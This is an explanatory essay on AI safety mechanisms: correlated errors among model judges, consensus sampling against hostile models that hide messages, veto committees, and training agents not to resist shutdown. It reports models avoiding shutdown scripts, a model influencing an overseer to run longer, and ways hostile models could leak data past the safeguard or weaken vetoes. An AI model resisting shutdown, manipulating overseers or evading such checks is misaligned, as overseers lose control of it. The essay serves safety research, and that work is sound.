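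Language models share many errors, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with one third for random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on more errors. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company. One pair from two different companies gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

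Researchers often summarise this dependence as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation, ρ, of 0.21 among ten judges, made by giving five small open models two different sets of instructions. At that correlation, ten judges count as about 3.5 independent judges, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 4.8.

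Stronger models were more alike. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, their accuracy averaged 71 percent and the correlation was 0.60. Their majority verdict was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than the average member.

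Forecasting errors matter most for a veto committee because its members vote on what they expect to happen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

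The effective number describes how well averaging cancels out errors, but a veto depends on how often every member misses the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, counted how often this happened. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the 1,000 items, many of which Kohli had chosen because people disagree on them. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

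When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9 percent of the time, while unanimous answers from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. Some of the unanimous "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, but that would not make the models any more independent.

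These results count against majority voting more than against a veto, which needs only one member to notice the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so if the group had answered only when all 15 agreed, it would have been wrong on at most 1.6 percent of them. But one wrong model would have been enough to keep the group from answering a question the others got right.

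Mixing strong and weak models makes the errors more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so if each had a veto, they would block many good answers. Copies of one model add very little. Adding a second judge that differed from an existing one only in the random seed used in training raised the effective number by 0.11.

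A single measure of correlation can miss these weaknesses. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers so that the errors fell mainly on judges easily swayed by the order of the two options. The correlation between the judges' votes dropped from 0.22 to 0.07, so the group looked more independent even though its majority verdicts had become less reliable.

### Comparing probabilities

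A committee that only inspects outputs cannot catch some harms, because every member will miss them. A model can hide a message in a picture so well that nobody can detect it by examining the picture, and it can plant security flaws in code that are similarly hard to find.

Consensus sampling, the procedure by Kalai and colleagues in which several generative models produce one output together, avoids inspection. It relies on the fact that a model which hides a message usually gives its own picture a much higher probability than an honest model would. The user chooses the number s of models that the safety guarantee should rely on, out of k in total, and a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round has three steps:

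1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Release y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k. Otherwise, start another round.

If R rounds pass without a release, the system abstains.

The guarantee is that

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models),

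where a model's risk is its own probability of producing an unsafe output. The proof is short. The chance of drawing y in a given round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of release leaves the average of the s lowest. That can't be more than the average over any particular s models, including the s safest. Each round therefore adds at most the average risk of the safest models, and there are at most R rounds. Nobody needs to know which models are safe or to define what counts as unsafe.

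The chance of abstaining depends on Z, the chance that a round ends in a release. Z is the average of the s lowest probabilities, added up over all possible outputs. Since every round has the same chance of success,

P(abstain) = (1 − Z)^R.

### Two honest models and a hostile one

Suppose each of three models can give one of two safe answers or a harmful one. Two are honest, and the third always gives the harmful answer. The user sets s to 2.

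| Output | Honest model 1 | Honest model 2 | Hostile model | Average of the two lowest | Chance of release if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer A | 59% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 61% |
| Safe answer B | 40% | 59% | 0% | 20% | 61% |
| Harmful answer | 1% | 1% | 100% | 1% | 3% |

Picking a model at random and using its answer would cause harm 34 percent of the time. Under consensus sampling, the chance that a round produces an answer, Z, is 20 + 20 + 1 = 41 percent. With one round, the system abstains 59 percent of the time and gives the harmful answer 1 percent of the time. With five rounds, it abstains only 7 percent of the time, but the chance of the harmful answer rises to 2.3 percent. The guaranteed upper limit on that chance for five rounds is 5 percent.

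The next table keeps five rounds and changes s.

| s | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 66% | 34% | 0% |

When s is 3, the two averages are always equal, so the system releases the first output it draws. When s is 1, every model has a veto. The hostile model gives both safe answers a probability of zero, so the system can release only the harmful answer, which the honest models very occasionally give.

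When s is 1, every answer the system releases is harmful, but the guarantee still holds because 4.9 percent of requests lead to harm, which is below the 5 percent limit. The guarantee limits how often a request leads to harm, but it doesn't limit the chance that a released answer is harmful. The hostile model could also make the system always abstain by putting all its probability on an answer the honest models would never produce.

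In general, an output is impossible to release only if at least s models give it zero probability. A hostile group smaller than s therefore can't block everything the honest models produce. This is why the limit on abstention that Kalai and colleagues prove requires a majority of the models to be safe.

### When honest models disagree

That limit also depends on how much the safe models overlap. To measure the overlap of two models, we take the lower of their two probabilities for each output and add these up. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models with no output in common have an overlap of 0. With three models, two of them safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

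(1 − overlap/2)^R.

If the overlap is 0.2, this is 0.9^R. Getting it below 1 percent takes 44 rounds, and the guarantee then allows 44 times the safe models' average risk. That bound is acceptable if an honest model hides a message once in a billion outputs, but useless if the model makes a harmful mistake once in a hundred.

The overlap shrinks as texts get longer. Suppose two honest models differ only in how often they use an optional comma. One uses it 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. For a single choice, their overlap is 0.8. For a text with 100 independent choices, it is about 0.04, even though the difference is harmless. Kalai and colleagues point out that good models may overlap more than this, because a model that starts with one style tends to keep to it. But they also cite experiments in which models trained by the same method overlapped very little.

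The procedure therefore needs models that usually behave alike but fail in different ways. Training them in the same way makes their ordinary behaviour more similar, but it also makes them more likely to share failures. One suggestion is to have a small, trusted model write the answer using short hints from larger models, so that the final texts stay close to what the small model would write. Another is to use the procedure for short answers with little room for style, such as a chemical formula or a yes or no.

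The main experiment avoided this difficulty. Two of its three sources were the same image model, run normally, so they overlapped completely. The third used that model to hide a fictitious credit card number in each picture. With 30 prompts and s set to 2, consensus sampling never released a picture with a hidden number. Choosing a source at random would have released one a third of the time. The system abstained on 37 percent of the prompts with one round, 23 percent with two, 10 percent with three and none with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12 percent. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a check that the method works as predicted, not as a test against the best available attacks.

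The guarantee also covers only one request at a time. A hostile model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits through each output, which is about 2.3 bits when R is 4. Each card number took up 67 bits, so leaking one would take at least 29 outputs. An agent that acts thousands of times a day would soon produce that many.

Shared errors limit the method too. To plant a hidden trigger that makes the system misbehave, an attacker would have to put it into more than k − s of the models, which may be hard if different organisations built them. But some prompts that get around safety training work on many models at once. Against such prompts, even the safest models are risky, and so is the system. Consensus sampling also does not prevent harms that build up over many harmless-looking outputs.

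### Always giving an answer

A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), objects that frequent abstention makes the system less useful, and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that always answers. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it selects up to s rejected outputs that had the best chances of release. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models give it, then returns the output with the largest total.

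The limit on risk then gains a second term:

R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ.

Here ρ is the chance that this last step returns an unsafe output. According to the paper, the second term becomes negligible as R grows. But when the safe models overlap very little, Z is close to zero and the last step decides most requests. If Z is 1 percent and R is 20, the last step decides 82 percent of them.

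The last step also relies on the highest probabilities, which a hostile model can raise arbitrarily. If the two remaining candidates in the three-model example are safe answer A and the harmful answer, the highest probability is 59 percent for A and 100 percent for the harmful answer. The system therefore returns the harmful answer, whereas ordinary consensus sampling would have abstained.

The paper tested both methods in simulations with groups of safe and unsafe models. On average, a safe model answered 77 percent of requests under the new method and 13 percent under the old one. This share is the paper's main measure, and it counts an abstention as a failure. The next table divides the remaining requests into abstentions and answers by unsafe models.

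| Situation | Method | Safe model answers | Abstains | Unsafe model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority of models unsafe | Original | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| | Always answers | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Half of models unsafe | Original | 16% | 73% | 12% |
| | Always answers | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| | Always answers | 68% | 0% | 32% |

The new method gives far more answers from safe models, but it also gives about twice as many from unsafe ones. That may be a good tradeoff for a chatbot whose users can ignore a bad answer, but it is a poor one for an agent whose actions are hard to undo, as long as doing nothing is safe or the agent can ask a person instead. We can't tell from the simulations how many answers were harmful, because they recorded only which kind of model each answer came from, and the unsafe models were made by altering the safe models'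 probabilities.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also describes a way to learn from failures. When somebody finds that an output was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that output the highest probability and stops using it for similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90 percent of the models identified this way were unsafe. But somebody has to notice the harm first, and a well-hidden message or security flaw may go unnoticed.

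## Would capable members keep their vetoes?

Members that can plan ahead and make binding agreements have a reason to trade some of their vetoes away. A suitable agreement raises every member's expected score, but it also lets through individual changes that some member counts as a loss, which the designer wanted the veto to stop. Members may still fail to reach an agreement if they disagree about the future or cannot hold each other to their promises.

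### How two members trade vetoes

Wentworth changed his mind about committees after an argument with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. Soares's account, *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, includes a simple case. Alice and Bob know they will soon receive one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. The other swaps their outcomes. If each has a veto and they decide only when the offer arrives, whoever would lose $1 refuses, and neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain almost $500,000.

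In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell apply this idea to David and John, the pair from an earlier example. David scores mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3, while John scores mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. Under the contract, John gives up his veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on moves from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose the pair is equally likely to start with any of the three toppings and then receives one offer to replace it. The offered topping is also equally likely to be any of the three. The table shows how often they end up with each topping.

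| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 19/9 | 19/9 |
| Both sign the contract | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 20/9 | 20/9 |

With the vetoes in place, the only trade the two members accept is from mushroom to pepperoni. The contract adds a one-in-nine chance of trading mushroom for anchovy and an equal chance of trading anchovy for pepperoni. The two changes to anchovy's share cancel out, so overall the contract replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both members prefer.

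The probabilities don't always balance. Suppose the pair starts with mushroom one time in six, pepperoni one time in three and anchovy half the time. If both gave up their vetoes completely, they would trade anchovy away three times as often as they acquired it, and David would lose on average. They can fix this by drawing a random number when they sign that removes David's veto with probability 1/3.

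| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2/18 | 7/18 | 9/18 | 43/18 | 34/18 |
| Both give them up completely | 1/18 | 10/18 | 7/18 | 42/18 | 39/18 |
| David gives his up with probability 1/3 | 1/18 | 8/18 | 9/18 | 44/18 | 35/18 |

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever a committee prefers some option B to another option A and can't rank a third option, C, against either. The contract combines a concession that makes the committee end up with C more often and one that makes it end up with C less often. With the right probabilities, these effects cancel, and the committee ends up with B more often and A less often. The members can keep signing such contracts until no such trio is left, after which a single utility function describes everything the committee does. Wentworth and Lorell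 offer this as an intuitive argument and leave a rigorous version to others.

The first pizza committee has no such trio among its four pizzas, because pepperoni and mushroom are the only two it can't rank. But if one of its members also likes soft drinks, the committee prefers a pepperoni pizza with a drink to one without, but can't rank either against a mushroom pizza. So almost any committee with a realistic range of options will have something to trade.

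### What the contract lets through

Once John has signed, the committee will sometimes trade mushroom for anchovy, which lowers his score from 2 to 1. He accepted that risk because it was a good bet by his own scores. But a designer who gave John a veto to prevent every change he dislikes no longer has that protection.

This matters more when a member protects something important. Suppose a factory committee has one member for output and one for the river, and expects one of two proposals, each equally likely. Dumping waste would raise the output member's score by 10 and lower the river member's by 4. Installing a filter would raise the river member's score by 10 and lower the output member's by 4. With vetoes, each member blocks the proposal that would lower its score, so the factory does neither. If both members agree to accept whichever proposal comes, each expects to gain 3, but there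 is an even chance that the factory dumps its waste and nothing offsets the harm to the river.

The river member would refuse this contract if it scored the dumping at −40, because it would then expect to lose 15. The protection it gives the river now depends on how large a penalty the designer assigned to dumping, as with any other gamble. A designer who understates the harm may build a member that gives up its veto for too little in return.

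Contracts do less damage when the harms are small, frequent and reversible. If the factory committee received a hundred such proposals, the river member would almost certainly end up better off. It would have no such assurance if the first proposal permanently destroyed the river or disabled an off switch.

Members may also lose their vetoes without negotiating. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their example is slightly odd, since David and John think only about the next trade when they vote but plan ahead when they sign. They reply that a designer or a training process might instead adjust the preferences in advance. Suppose an engineer trains a network on the sum of David's and John's scores. The network earns 38/9 on average if it respects both vetoes and 40/9 if it behaves as though David and John had signed, so training would push it towards the second. An engineer can avoid this by counting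 the votes in a separate program that training doesn't change.

That program must still decide what the members vote on. In several earlier examples, the committee had to vote on whole plans so that, for instance, an agent could open a door and then close it. "Accept whichever proposal comes" is also a plan, and both members of the factory committee would approve it. A rule that compares average scores therefore allows the same deals that a contract would. The designer could instead require that a plan leave no member worse off in any possible outcome, but almost every useful plan carries some risk and would fail that test.

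### What could prevent a deal

David and John need similar expectations about the offers they will get. When they trade mushroom for anchovy, David gains 2 points and John loses 1. When they trade anchovy for pepperoni, David loses 1 and John gains 2. Suppose John gives up his veto completely. If David thinks chances to trade anchovy for pepperoni are five times as common as chances to trade mushroom for anchovy, he expects to gain only if he gives up his own veto with a probability below 40 percent. If John thinks the two are equally common, he expects to gain only if that probability is above 50 percent, so they can't agree on one. When their expectations differ in the other direction, both may sign a contract that ends up harming one of them, just as people with conflicting forecasts will both accept a bet. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members might use bets or insurance to reach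 a contract that their different beliefs would otherwise prevent.

They also need a way to enforce the contract. Once the pair has an anchovy pizza, David's favourite, he would rather veto any trade for pepperoni. If David can take back his promise, John has no reason to make his own. Members can't make promises when a program calculates their votes from fixed scores, but separate AI models might find a way. Some writers suggest that two agents could watch the construction of a joint successor, check its code together and then hand over all their resources to it. This is easier when the code states each agent's goal explicitly than when the agents are neural networks whose goals nobody can read. This arrangement also gives an agent a reason to change itself before the talks begin. For example, an agent that falsely claims to be furious whenever it gets less than half the cake could rewrite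 itself to make the claim true.

A contract about particular toppings may soon be out of date. Suppose David and John like sausage best, and many vegetarians want to swap a sausage pizza for a mushroom one. Both would then value a mushroom pizza because they could trade it for sausage, and would value it less as the time for trading ran out or the vegetarians left. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the members may have to agree on a policy that responds to such changes, which takes more foresight than giving up a single veto.

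Even with shared forecasts and binding promises, the members must still agree on how to divide the gains. In the second pizza example, both David and John benefit if David gives up his veto with any probability between 1/6 and 2/3. At 1/6 David gets all the benefit, and at 2/3 John does. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of their gains, would choose 5/12. But if John insists on 0.6 and David on 0.2, and each waits for the other to give way, they end up with no contract.

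Larger committees give more members the chance to hold out. If a contract worth 10 points needs ten signatures and each member demands 2 points, nobody can meet all the demands. Similarly, in Miller and Vanberg's laboratory groups, players rejected more offers when everyone's vote was needed. However, two members can sometimes trade vetoes without the rest. David and John's contract doesn't remove the veto of a third member who never signed it. A member that refuses every deal therefore keeps its own veto, but it can't stop the others from giving up theirs.

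Private information makes bargaining harder still. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to themselves. They proved that when a trade may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens unless an outsider subsidises it. Each side has a reason to misstate its value to get a better price. If both values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best procedure completes only 56 percent of worthwhile trades, but these are the more valuable ones and yield 84 percent of the possible gains.

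Members of a veto committee might face the same obstacle if none of them knew how much a veto was worth to the others. Agents that can prove what they want could avoid it, but producing the proof might take more resources than the deal would gain them. If the members' utility functions are written openly in the same program, their preferences would not be private.

Human markets suggest that groups often fail to take such gains. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if vetoes keep a market from acting like a single agent, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts. Yet most economists deny that real markets behave like a single agent. Soares accepts that many existing systems pass up certain gains, and that the organs of a body don't make side deals. But he argues in the *stylized dialogue* that members that are smart and want more resources would fight to set up the channels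 they need for trading.

### Would the members want to merge?

A contract that settles every disagreement turns the committee into one agent with one utility function. Some critics argue that members would not want this, because the merged agent doesn't represent each member's interests separately. Suppose Alice's score is the number of cakes she gets and Bob's is the number he gets. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of the two scores gives every cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cakes, so a tiny bribe could persuade it to give them all to Bob. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the larger weight, but the loser would want to break the agreement.

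Two members might do better if each keeps some control, for example by letting one cut a cake and the other choose a piece. This procedure also works for cakes they didn't foresee when they agreed to it. Unlike a weighted sum, it doesn't require either member to trust the other's description of what it wants.

Defenders of merging reply that the cake example is a special case. If each extra cake is worth less than the last, a weighted sum can favour sharing. Suppose each person's score is the square root of their number of cakes and the weights are equal. Splitting 100 cakes evenly between two people then yields a sum of about 14.1, while giving them all to one person yields 10.

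Merging can help even when every cake is worth the same. Suppose a daily budget buys 100 cakes for whichever of two people is cheaper to supply that day, or 50 for the other. Each person is the cheaper one half the time. Each averages 50 cakes a day if the agent always spends the whole budget on the cheaper person, but only 37.5 if it splits the budget evenly.

In theory, the defenders are right about members that can foresee every situation and trust each other completely. If a bargain between such members leaves no way to raise one member's score without lowering another's, it maximises some weighted sum of their scores, sometimes with a random draw to settle ties. Members that lack such foresight or trust have a reason to keep some vetoes as insurance, even though the vetoes will sometimes block a good trade. The veto is therefore a less secure safety measure as members become more capable,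 because better forecasts and more reliable promises both weaken the case for keeping it.

### Planning ahead without ranking everything

David and John lose out because they compare each offer only with the pizza they have. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that an agent can avoid such losses by looking ahead, without completing its preferences. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers all the plans it could still carry out. It discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, or that was worse than a plan available when it made an earlier choice. It may then pick any plan that remains.

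Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza and know that somebody will offer anchovy for mushroom and then pepperoni for anchovy. If each can veto any trade, they keep the mushroom pizza. Under Petersen's rule, the agent rules out keeping mushroom because both David and John prefer pepperoni to it. The agent accepts anchovy and may then keep it or trade it for pepperoni. It avoids the worst plan without ranking anchovy against pepperoni. Petersen proves that agents following this rule never settle on a plan worse than another they could have carried out, and he extends the result to choices with uncertain outcomes.

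But this agent no longer gives its members a veto. It might stop at anchovy, which John likes less than the mushroom pizza they began with. A designer could restore the veto by allowing only plans that leave every member at least as well off as under the status quo. The pair would then trade mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, as long as David couldn't cancel the second trade.

The earlier problem returns if the second offer might never come. If there is a 60 percent chance that John can trade anchovy for pepperoni, he expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 from the plan, compared with 2 for keeping mushroom. He therefore votes for the plan, even though it has a 40 percent chance of leaving him with anchovy.

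Critics of incomplete preferences also worry about what Petersen calls trammelling. If an agent must never settle for less than it could have had, its earlier choices may restrict its later ones until it behaves as if it ranked everything. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it chose the direction arbitrarily, so it still doesn't prefer the hay.

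In a comment on the essay, Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion to the start. An agent might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses its off switch, and then prevent people from pressing it. The agent's behavior after choosing matters more for safety than whether it could have chosen differently.

Petersen also has results for agents that don't foresee all their future choices. If the agent later discovers new choices among the same final options, its earlier decisions never force it to rank options it couldn't compare. If new options appear, some trammelling can occur, but only to a limited extent. Petersen sorts the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two within a class and none across classes, and proves that at least one option in each class remains open to arbitrary choice.

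Many veto committees can't use this limit, because their options don't sort into such classes. For example, plain cheese is worse than both mushroom and anchovy for David and for John. Plain cheese would have to share a class with both toppings, but mushroom and anchovy can't be in the same class because the committee can't compare them.

### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either a longer or a shorter life, and so has a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Even if it valued two lives equally, any improvement to the longer one would make it prefer that one. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same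 length. Such an agent might prefer making ten paperclips before a shutdown at noon to making five, but have no preference between either of those lives and any life that ends at one o'clock.

Such an agent isn't a veto committee. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random, whereas a committee keeps the status quo. He thinks a drawback of the committee's rule is that some choices have no obvious status quo.

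Thornley argues that choosing at random need not make the agent resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent rarely knows exactly how long it will run. Whatever it does, it gives every possible length some chance, so allowing and resisting shutdown are gambles over the same set of lengths. The agent can prefer one such gamble to another.

In a prompt from a later experiment, an AI is drafting a speech for a mayor and may shut down early or late. It can spend time changing the odds, but doing so lowers the quality of the speech.

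| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score changes the odds of early shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the scores separately for each length of time before shutdown. Leaving the odds alone scores better whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent leaves them alone. We can think of each length as a committee member, and changing the odds is worse for both members.

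Thornley calls this property Neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths. He proves that Neutrality follows if the agent has preferences only between gambles over the same lengths and never gives anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between. The argument rules out resistance only when the agent would have to give something up to resist. If the agent could change the odds without giving anything up, and the speech were just as good, Neutrality would not require it to leave the odds alone.

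Thornley also argues that a capable agent can avoid losing money without completing its preferences, by making a plan and sticking to it, as Garrabrant's married couple did. He grants that some philosophers think it irrational to let past plans decide between present options, but his argument requires only that agents can do so. This removes one reason for an agent to complete its preferences, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to defend its incomplete preferences if later training rewards it for running longer.

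### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley's training method rewards an agent less for repeating the same length. The agent plays a series of rounds that look identical to it. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin worth c is

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a life of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in all of the first four rounds. In the fifth, another long life multiplies its reward by 0.81, while a short one multiplies it by 1.23. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random each time and then collecting as many coins as it can.

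*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* first tried this in 2024 on simple agents that kept their estimates in a table, and it worked well. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried it on neural networks. Their agents collect coins in gridworlds and can press a button that delays shutdown. They measured how randomly the agents chose between run lengths, with 0 meaning always the same length and 1 meaning an even split. On worlds not seen in training, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, and those with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. A split of roughly 78 to 22 would give a similar score.

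Unexpectedly, the neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in a life of the length they chose, 74 percent compared with 67 and 64 percent for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from overfitting to the training worlds.

They then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written choices between shorter and longer tasks. Before training, Qwen chose the longer task 99.5 percent of the time and Llama 79 percent. After training, both chose it very close to half the time and almost always chose the better result for the length they picked.

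The harder test used 500 prompts like the one about the mayor's speech, where a model could pay to change the odds of shutdown. The models had not trained on any choices with odds in them. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of changing the odds | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where changing the odds was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

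The training therefore carried over to a new kind of choice, but only partly. A neutral agent should never give anything up to change the odds, and the models still gave that option a probability of 23 to 30 percent. Llama also generalized too broadly and became less likely to change the odds even when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer in order to run longer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 percent.

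In all these tests, the models picked from a short list of described options. None could rewrite its own preferences or bargain with another agent, so the tests didn't measure whether a capable agent would stay neutral once it could do either.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents give up too much. If a short life offers one coin and a long life offers a hundred, the trained agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. Cullen and colleagues would give it a perfect score for usefulness, because they compare its result only with the best possible result for the length it chose. The loss grows without limit as the long life becomes more valuable.

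Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. An agent that always chose the long life would collect more coins, but it would also show the preference for running longer that they want to remove. Thornley expects agents to lose less usefulness in real use, where they seldom choose directly how long to run. His agent would act as if it couldn't affect when it shuts down and would otherwise pursue its goal normally. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

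Thorstad also questions whether this sacrifice is necessary. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the prompt included a request to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling the models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 percent.

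Thorstad concludes that clear instructions may solve much of the problem of getting an agent to stop when asked. An agent that cares about what people want can prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop when asked, just as his dog drops something it would rather eat when told to. Thornley hopes for such agents too, but he wants a safeguard that would still work if training failed to produce them.
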